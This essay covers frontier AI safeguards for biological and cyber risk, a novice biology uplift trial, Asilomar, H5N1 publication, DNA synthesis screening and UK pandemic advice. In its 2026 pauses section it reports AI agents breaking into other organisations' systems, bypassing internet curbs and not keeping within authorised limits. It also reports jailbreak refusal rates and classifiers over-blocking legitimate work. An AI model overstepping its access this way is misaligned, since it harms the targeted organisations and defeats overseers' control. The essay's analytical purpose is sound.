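Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to use ASL-3 protections for its next top model before it knew whether the model would need them. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was well below the threshold for requiring them but had improved on relevant tests. Anthropic wanted the protections ready in advance, with time to correct their faults. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers thought it was different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic still could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold, and noted that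 this takes longer to determine the closer a model gets.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 anyway. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. The company also tightened security against theft of the model's weights and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, classes a model as having "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this but treated it as High as a precaution. An OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible"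 to release the system without comprehensive safeguards (Fortune, 2025). In August, OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biosecurity, praised the decision as an example for other developers. The decision was reasonable, but "no definitive evidence" is a poor guide for anyone who wants to copy it, because there is also no definitive evidence against many models that nobody thinks of restricting. Anthropic's account is more useful because it names the findings that raised the doubt.

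### What 153 novices could do

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from summer 2025 that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. For eight weeks, 77 people could use the internet and the leading AI models, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks relevant to producing viruses. The models included Claude Opus 4 and had no safety classifiers, so the trial bears directly on Anthropic's decision.

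The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By that estimate, if 10 per cent of novices could complete a task without AI, about 14 per cent could complete it with AI, with an interval from 7 to 26 per cent. People with AI also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

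The trial was too small for its main result to prove that the safeguards of 2025 were unnecessary. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so the result cannot show that AI had no effect.

Supporters of the safeguards could cite the estimate of 1.42, but its interval also includes no effect and even a lower chance of success. The trial is better evidence against the most alarming claims, because the researchers would almost certainly have noticed if mid-2025 models had made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at this kind of work.

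The setting also limits the study's conclusions. Participants did not have to find materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. They were novices, who may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, so the results provide little evidence about trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

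Even an exact ratio would not settle whether the safeguards were worthwhile, because nobody knows how likely novices are to carry out a successful biological attack without AI. If that chance were, for illustration, 1 in 1,000 each year, multiplying it by 1.4 would add a chance of 1 in 2,500, and multiplying it by 2.62 would add about 1 in 600. Either increase could justify a modest safeguard if an attack might kill thousands of people. Success on separate laboratory tasks also may not translate into successful attacks at the same rate.

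Anthropic had none of these results when it released Opus 4. The trial began a month later, and the researchers published it in February 2026, nine months after the release. If Anthropic had waited, it would have had to withhold the model or sell it without the new protections for those nine months, and it still would not have had a clear answer. The precaution was sensible on the evidence of May 2025, whatever a better trial might later show.

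### Doubt that persuades nobody else

Six days after the trial's publication, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials had not resolved the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time each trial ended.

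Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the finding would persuade other companies and governments to act too. It now acknowledged that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for doing so. This seriously limits the "cannot rule out" standard. A company can reverse the burden of proof for its own products, but a rival or a legislature may still want proof of danger before accepting a restriction, so the standard protects the public only from the models of companies that adopt it.

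### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for models' ability to help with biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (9 June 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had reached CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help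 well-resourced attackers.

One reason for its concern was an exercise in which six teams planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. The teams had 16 hours for work that graders thought would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few for firm conclusions, and no team worked without AI, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. But the exercise tested people with doctorates, whom the novice trial left out, and its results are a good reason not to generalise from novices to experts.

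Anthropic applied the "cannot rule out" standard less strictly to CB-2 than to CB-1. If any serious doubt had been enough to trigger CB-2, it would have treated the model as having crossed both thresholds. Instead it relied on its best judgement that the model fell short of CB-2, and added classifiers that restrict advanced biological research in Fable 5. It kept its existing ASL-3 security, although it thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's full biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe that such states were making this a priority, a judgement that may be right but is harder to check than a model's test scores.

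Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the second time "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with other organisations, run more exercises with people and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated CB-2 test since May. Their advice is sound because a judgement that a model falls just short of a threshold depends heavily on how good the tests are.

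### How OpenAI settled the question about Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing, and cited its handling of biology in 2025 as a precedent.

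On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from recently disclosed flaws. In separate assessments led by specialists, Astra found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and showed that an attacker could exploit them.

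The process took 25 days. Testers could answer the question much faster than in biology because software tests take hours and can closely resemble a real attack. A model that exploits an unknown flaw in a real browser has demonstrated the capability being tested. Biologists cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks and guess how much success on those tasks means.

The Astra case shows that a suspicion can be well founded before there is proof, but not that most such suspicions are, because it is only one case and OpenAI made the final judgement about its own model. The company also has a commercial interest in describing its models as powerful, although describing Astra this way delayed parts of its development and release.

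Confirming the risk did not stop the release either. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm sufficiently, and that it planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, about one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, leaving classifiers and monitoring to catch it.

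### What the safeguards cost users

The companies have published very few figures on what users lose. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its classifiers needed only "moderate" extra computing and would inevitably block some legitimate content. In 2026 it called the burden of ASL-3 on the company reasonable, but that assessment did not cover the burden on its customers.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a restricted subject, Anthropic's apps pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The best figure on the effect of this comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which reports that more than 95 per cent of sessions are unaffected. This average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If 2 per cent of sessions were about biology and the classifiers diverted all of them, 98 per cent of sessions would still be unaffected, but biologists would be unable to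 use Fable 5 for biology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions it diverts is "sometimes comically" broad.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the classifiers broad so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. The classifiers therefore blocked more legitimate answers than the danger alone required. Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers fuller access, but students and small laboratories may find it hard to qualify.

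OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run. It warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but gave no figure for how often this would happen.

Most interruptions will be false alarms if dangerous users are rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 comes from somebody trying to make a weapon, and a classifier catches that session but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will interrupt about 1,000 legitimate sessions for each dangerous one. That may still be worthwhile, since a weaker answer is a small loss compared with helping an attack. The loss is greater if the interrupted sessions include work on a vaccine or an urgent repair to a hospital's computers.

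### What would justify lifting a precaution

In 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to switch off the ASL-3 protections if it determined that a model did not cross the threshold. To use that right fairly, a company would have to decide in advance how much help a model may give an attacker. It should then check whether the top of the uncertainty interval is below that limit, because under a reversed burden of proof, failing to find an effect is not enough.

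If the company would accept a model that made novices up to 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the trial's upper limit of 2.62 is far too high. A trial with four times as many participants, about 600, would roughly halve the uncertainty, which shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. If the central estimate stayed the same, the interval would run from about 1.0 to 1.9, and the upper limit would still be too high. The interval would probably be wider than that, because some of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, which more participants would not remove.

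A better trial would also give participants more than the four hours of AI training they had in this one, and set tasks that more of them could finish. It would still take months, so its results would apply to a model that the company had already replaced. But if the trial cleared that model, the company could reasonably lift the same precaution for models that were less capable in every relevant respect. Anthropic already makes distinctions of this kind. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5, which scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research ability, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

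A company might also argue that its safeguards achieve nothing because a rival offers the same capabilities without them. If true, that would be a good reason to drop them, but every company could use this argument to justify matching the least careful one. A company that makes it should therefore have to show that the rival's model provides the same help.

Narrowing a safeguard will often make more sense than removing it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can relax a classifier for one subject or one group of users and tighten it again the same day, although it cannot take back answers the model has already given. OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra's cyber capabilities for people who defend computer systems. Its early testers could report how often the safeguards block legitimate work and how often they miss attempted misuse, the two figures that matter most for that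 decision.

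## Whether experts can police their own field

A company that decides when to relax its own safeguards is regulating itself. Biologists have done much the same since the 1970s, and people who think self-regulation works usually cite a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast.

### From a moratorium to graded rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus, for example, might make laboratory workers ill or spread beyond the laboratory.

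In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists, including David Baltimore, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows scientists complied. The signatories also asked for an international meeting, and about 140 people, mostly biologists, came to Asilomar in February 1975.

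The scientists at Asilomar replaced the moratorium with graded rules. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, recommended that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Riskier work needed a better-isolated laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it, and scientists were to postpone a few experiments.

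Under this scheme, research could resume before anyone had proved it safe, and the precautions could change as estimates of the risk changed. NIH made similar rules a condition of its funding in June 1976. It began to loosen them in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. By then, tests had shown that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and no known illness had resulted from the research.

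Supporters of self-regulation can fairly claim that scientists stopped voluntarily, agreed on rules and revised them when the evidence changed. The swine flu advisers of 1976 never revised their advice in this way. But the clean record is weak evidence that self-regulation can contain a serious danger, because the danger here seems to have been small.

The scientists were also under pressure. In 1974 David Baltimore, one of the organisers, described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. (The quotation comes from GMWatch, a campaign site that opposes self-regulation.) His worry was realistic. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and in 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the research, though it passed none. Also in 1977, researchers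 in San Francisco used bacterial material that NIH had not yet certified, and the public learned of it only months later.

### The questions Asilomar left out

*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any particular rule. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), which Hurlbut wrote with Krishanu Saha and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, criticises the meeting more fully. It argues that the organisers defined the problem as laboratory safety, which made biologists the obvious people to solve it. The meeting set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and it gave the public no say in which risks or benefits mattered.

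Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks the Asilomar conference may have made it harder for scientists to take public concerns around the world seriously, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025).

The narrow agenda was practical, because 140 people could agree on containment in four days but probably not on weapons or ethics. Biologists were also the right people to judge whether a bacterium would survive in a drain. But the critics are right that expertise in containment gave biologists no special authority over what the technology should be for. Nobody knows what a wider meeting would have decided, so the claim that it would have prevented the later disputes over genetically modified crops is much harder to support.

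The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to answer some of this criticism by inviting social scientists, artists, early-career researchers and indigenous organisations. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) lists five themes for the meeting: pathogens and weapons, AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells and mirror life, the use of organisms outside conventional containment, and the future of biotechnology.

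Participants produced 27 statements, which they called entreaties. Each needed at least 30 named supporters, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. About 300 people attended, so a statement could be published with the support of about one participant in ten. That rule suits a meeting meant to record many views, but it means that publication is weak evidence of what the participants as a whole would accept. The entreaties are also not binding on anyone.

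Inviting a wider group did not satisfy everyone. A participant whose account GMWatch published wrote that most of those present effectively worked in biotechnology. Groups concerned with farming, ecology and human genetics issued a critical open statement. The broader group of 2025 discussed far more than the narrow group of 1975 but settled much less. The 1975 group had agreed on rules that NIH could enforce.

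### The bird flu papers

The ferret experiments with H5N1 bird flu were a harder test, because the work was already finished and many scientists thought the danger was real. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers. Only selected scientists would receive the full versions. The board was concerned about the risk of bioterrorism or an accidental release, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

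The following month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to a year. In February a panel convened by WHO backed full publication. Its members doubted that anyone could quickly set up a lawful system for sharing the details with only some scientists.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Yoshihiro Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Ron Fouchier's paper after further revision.

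According to NIH, the board considered clarifications in the manuscripts, advice from flu specialists, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and security information. It concluded that the findings would help people who monitor wild flu viruses and that the papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research.

These are respectable reasons for changing one's mind, but Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that by mid-February the board was also being pressed to overturn its first decision. It quotes David Fidler, a professor of international law: "The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it." Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that NIH had arranged the agenda and speakers to produce the result it got.

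His complaint shows why a funder should not organise the review of work it has paid for, though it doesn't prove that the majority was wrong. The timing was an even bigger problem. By December 2011 the viruses existed and many people knew roughly what the researchers had done, so it was too late for the board to ask whether the experiments should take place. It could choose only between publishing and partial secrecy. American policy has since moved the main decision to the funding stage.

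### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have had more time to test voluntary rules. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed that gene synthesis could be misused. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s. Many suppliers later joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check both the sequences ordered and the customers.

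Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, calls this arrangement largely an "honor system". He explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale. A supplier that skips screening may win the order. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out that several screening tools are free, but a company still has to pay staff to investigate suspicious orders.

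Compliance by nearly all suppliers may not be enough, because one careless supplier can undo much of what the others achieve. Suppose that 20 suppliers each have a 95 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous order, independently of one another. The chance that all 20 would refuse is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36 per cent.

This helps explain why the industry has asked for regulation. In June 2026 the heads of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, among the risks. Established suppliers do have a commercial reason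 to want their rivals to bear the same costs, but that does not make the rule a bad one.

By late 2026 the law still had large gaps:

| Place | State of the rules | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, who must buy from approved suppliers |
| European Union | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025, still under consultation in June 2026 | Nobody yet under the proposal |
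| United Kingdom | Guidance since 2024, with ministers considering legislation in August 2026 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |

The American policy is the most detailed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that approved suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. They must use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also requires benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, to block any job that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions.

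NIST will test suppliers instead of relying on their word, and a buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Both measures improve on the honour system, but a privately funded customer can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen its customers, and a later administration can revise the policy.

Two bills would extend screening to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and was in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills early in its next term.

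The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that one option for Britain is to amend existing law so that suppliers must check customers and report suspicious orders. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* describes new biosecurity safeguards in the proposed EU act, which is mainly meant to help European biotechnology companies grow. Hopkins thinks strict American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

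### What AI developers copied from biology

Anthropic borrowed from biosafety levels for its AI Safety Levels, and with them adopted Asilomar's central idea that precautions should increase with the estimated risk. It could not also copy the institutions that surround a laboratory.

| | American laboratory working with a listed dangerous agent | Anthropic's AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the levels | CDC and NIH | Anthropic |
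| Who inspects | Federal inspectors | Anthropic, and outsiders it invites |
| Who can stop the work | The government or the laboratory | Mostly Anthropic |
| Who can relax the rules | The government | Anthropic |

In 2019, the CDC suspended work with federally listed pathogens and toxins at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland after inspectors found safety failures. NIH requires the biosafety committees of institutions it funds to include at least two people with no other connection to the institution. Oversight is much weaker for privately funded American laboratories that use no listed pathogens or toxins, so AI oversight is closer to that of the least regulated part of biology.

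The estimates also differ. A laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling and what illness it causes, while an AI developer has to infer a new model's abilities from tests. The developer then usually sells access to the model, whereas a laboratory tries to contain its organism.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it was free to change its own rules. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

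A serious argument for the change is that the public may be no safer if one careful company stops and a less careful one overtakes it. But competitors are usually close behind, so the exception applies when a pledge would be most needed. By contrast, a laboratory losing a race to publish cannot lower its own containment requirements for a listed agent. Outsiders can't rely much on an if-then commitment that a company can withdraw before the trigger is reached.

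### The pauses of 2026

Both leading companies did stop some work later that year, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Made public | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. |
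| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, until it had more safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reports differ on what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links it to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was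 authorised to do.

Shelving a finished model is expensive, so these decisions are better evidence of restraint than a published policy. They also undermine the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. However, the companies acted only after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. The scientists of 1974 stopped before any accident and then agreed on common rules with their rivals.

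Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to that in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He called for outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see problems that a company has not noticed or would prefer not to mention. Their value will depend on whether they can publish what they find and whether the company can dismiss them for it.

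On 29 September, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

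Legislators in Illinois and California have also taken up outside audits, and an audit required by law is harder to abandon than one a company promises. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required annual audits of the largest models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose how far outside assessors were involved, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. As signed, it does not require an audit. A compulsory audit would be comparable to a laboratory inspection only if the auditor could examine models before release and someone could act on a bad result.

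### When self-restraint has held

The record suggests that experts can restrain themselves more easily when few people have to agree, they lose little by stopping, they depend on the same funder, and they expect a law if they fail.

| | Few actors | Low cost | Shared funder | Credible threat of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes, a few months' delay | Largely NIH in the US | Yes | Held until scientists agreed on rules |
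| Bird flu pause, 2012–13 | Yes | Moderate | Largely NIH in the US | Yes | Held for a year |
| DNA screening | No | Moderate, including lost orders | No | Weak for most of the period | Many suppliers screen, but others need not |
| AI pauses, 2026 | Fairly few | No | No | Mixed | Separate pauses on each company's own terms |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the first two had nearly all of them. But the losses from stopping probably explain a good deal. A biologist who waited in 1974 lost some time, as did most competitors, whereas an AI company that waits may lose customers and investors to a rival that continues.

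In autumn 2026, an AI company could reasonably doubt that breaking its promises would lead to legislation. Trump vowed on the day of the accord never to "stifle" AI, although the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI developers and OpenAI itself had called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in September.

A government can supply some of the missing conditions without a new law. NIH had influence over biologists because it paid for their work. Hopkins recommends using federal purchasing in a similar way to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, and a government that buys AI services could require its suppliers to accept independent inspection. Such a requirement would have less effect on a company that sells mainly to private customers, and the new DNA policy leaves the same gap.

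## Which experts governments should trust, and on what

Officials depend on experts when they close schools or inspect an AI company. Those experts may tell them what is happening, what will happen or what ought to be done. An epidemiologist may be the best person to estimate how many people have a virus today, but will be less reliable about how many will have it in three months. Epidemiologists also have no special authority on how much schooling a country should give up to slow the spread.

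Many practical questions mix these claims. Early in 2020, for example, British officials had to choose whether to start with strict measures and relax them later or start with light measures and add more. The choice depended on how the virus spread and on how much liberty people would give up to avoid infection.

### How SAGE came to recommend a policy

British ministers got most of their scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together different specialists for each crisis. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions (Hallett, 2025). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, led the group and briefed ministers.

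Neil Ferguson, a member of SAGE, told MPs in March 2020 that the group did not recommend policy. The philosopher Jonathan Birch checked this claim against SAGE's minutes in *Science and policy in extremis* (2021). He calls advice "normatively light" if it describes options and their likely effects, and "normatively heavy" if it endorses one of them. He found that SAGE's advice was mostly light until the end of February and then became heavier.

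| Date in 2020 | What the advisers wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Whether to start with strict or light measures is "a political decision" |
| 5 March | "The science supports" isolating patients and their households, and later protecting vulnerable people |
| 9 March | Using only some of the available measures "would be ideal" |
| 16 March | Ferguson's team calls suppressing the epidemic "the only viable strategy", and SAGE's modelling subgroup agrees that the government should follow it |
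| 18 March | The evidence supports closing schools nationwide |

The advice of early March depended on a value judgement. SAGE feared that suppressing the virus in spring would lead to a worse wave in autumn, so it preferred to let the epidemic continue at a slower pace. This choice required weighing infections now against infections later, but the phrase "the science supports" made it look purely technical.

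Birch warns of an accountability gap. If scientists recommend a single policy and ministers accept it, ministers can defend themselves only by saying that they trusted their advisers, and voters cannot remove the advisers. He still thinks scientists may recommend a single policy in a grave emergency, if that policy is the only way to avert a catastrophe and a neutral list of options would not reliably lead ministers to choose it. In his view, the advice to suppress the epidemic met these conditions.

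But the advisers themselves decide whether the conditions hold, and on 5 March they also believed they were preventing a disaster. Birch replies that this earlier belief was unjustified because it relied too heavily on one "reasonable worst-case scenario". In that scenario, the virus infected 80 per cent of the population in about nine weeks and killed 1 per cent of those infected, or about 520,000 people. The advisers also assumed that restrictions could last only 13 to 17 weeks and that no vaccine would arrive in time.

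Those assumptions were very pessimistic about what a government could do, but others were too optimistic about time. SAGE assumed that infections doubled every four to six days and that surveillance would reveal the epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak. Together, the pessimism and the optimism made waiting look sensible. Birch is right about these faults, but an adviser who shares a mistaken assumption will not notice that the conditions for an exception have not been met. Advisers who recommend a policy should therefore at least state the assumptions and value judgements behind it, so that a minister can reject them.

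### What "following the science" meant

Ministers often said they were guided by the science. *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* (Cairney, 2021) argues that in practice this meant "our scientists". It draws on research into lobbying, which finds that insiders gain influence by keeping disagreements private and accepting the government's definition of the problem, while outsiders can criticise freely but have less effect. Cairney also found that policy before the first lockdown closely matched SAGE's advice, which counts against the common complaint that ministers ignored their scientists.

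Politics also influenced what the scientists studied. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such measures were politically acceptable. Ministers were waiting to hear what was possible and had not stated their objectives clearly, so the scientists were guessing what ministers would accept.

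The slogan became less accurate as the pandemic went on. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk. In a later article for the London School of Economics, Birch wrote that records from that autumn suggest the Cabinet Office pressed SAGE to adopt optimistic assumptions about how well the government could control the virus. Ministers also received little economic modelling, and the process for getting economic and social advice was much less transparent. According to the extract in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry concluded that the slogan wrongly implied that SAGE's advice alone determined decisions, and that this may have contributed to threats against scientists.

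### Consensus and groupthink

The Inquiry's harshest criticism of groupthink concerns the years before the pandemic. In its first report, it called groupthink a "systemic flaw", according to Civil Service World, and found that advisory groups had too little freedom to dissent, according to The Independent. In its second report, however, it credited SAGE with high-quality advice under intense pressure.

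It still found weaknesses in how SAGE chose its members and recorded their views. The organisers had no systematic way of finding experts and tended to invite people they knew. Researchers from two London institutions dominated the modelling subgroup. SAGE's minutes gave a consensus view, left out minority opinions and only occasionally recorded how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, who belonged to the modelling subgroup, thought presenting a single view gave ministers too few options.

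Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended consensus. He said that a prime minister who heard several conflicting opinions would ask which one to believe, and would then be relying on one person. The Inquiry broadly agreed. One of the modelling subgroup's leaders estimated that reaching consensus added at most two days. With infections doubling about every four days, a two-day delay multiplies them by about 1.4, which is a small increase compared with the effect of the weeks lost in February.

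Van-Tam's argument is a good reason to give ministers a central view, but not to leave out the dissent. The Institute for Government notes the Inquiry's finding that scientists, including Vallance, were wrong to advise against early lockdowns. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the Inquiry never explored why advisers accepted faulty assumptions without challenge. Heneghan has a stake in the dispute, because he was one of the scientists Boris Johnson met in September 2020 to hear a challenge to SAGE's advice. Their question is still fair, though, and it is harder to answer when minutes leave out objections.

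### The dispute over airborne transmission

On 28 March 2020, WHO announced that the coronavirus was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It said people caught the virus from contaminated surfaces or from large droplets, which soon fall to the ground. Many scientists thought people were also inhaling aerosols, particles small enough to float in a room for minutes or hours. Handwashing and keeping a distance would give good protection if WHO was right, but if aerosols also spread the virus, people needed ventilation too, and masks even when they stood well apart.

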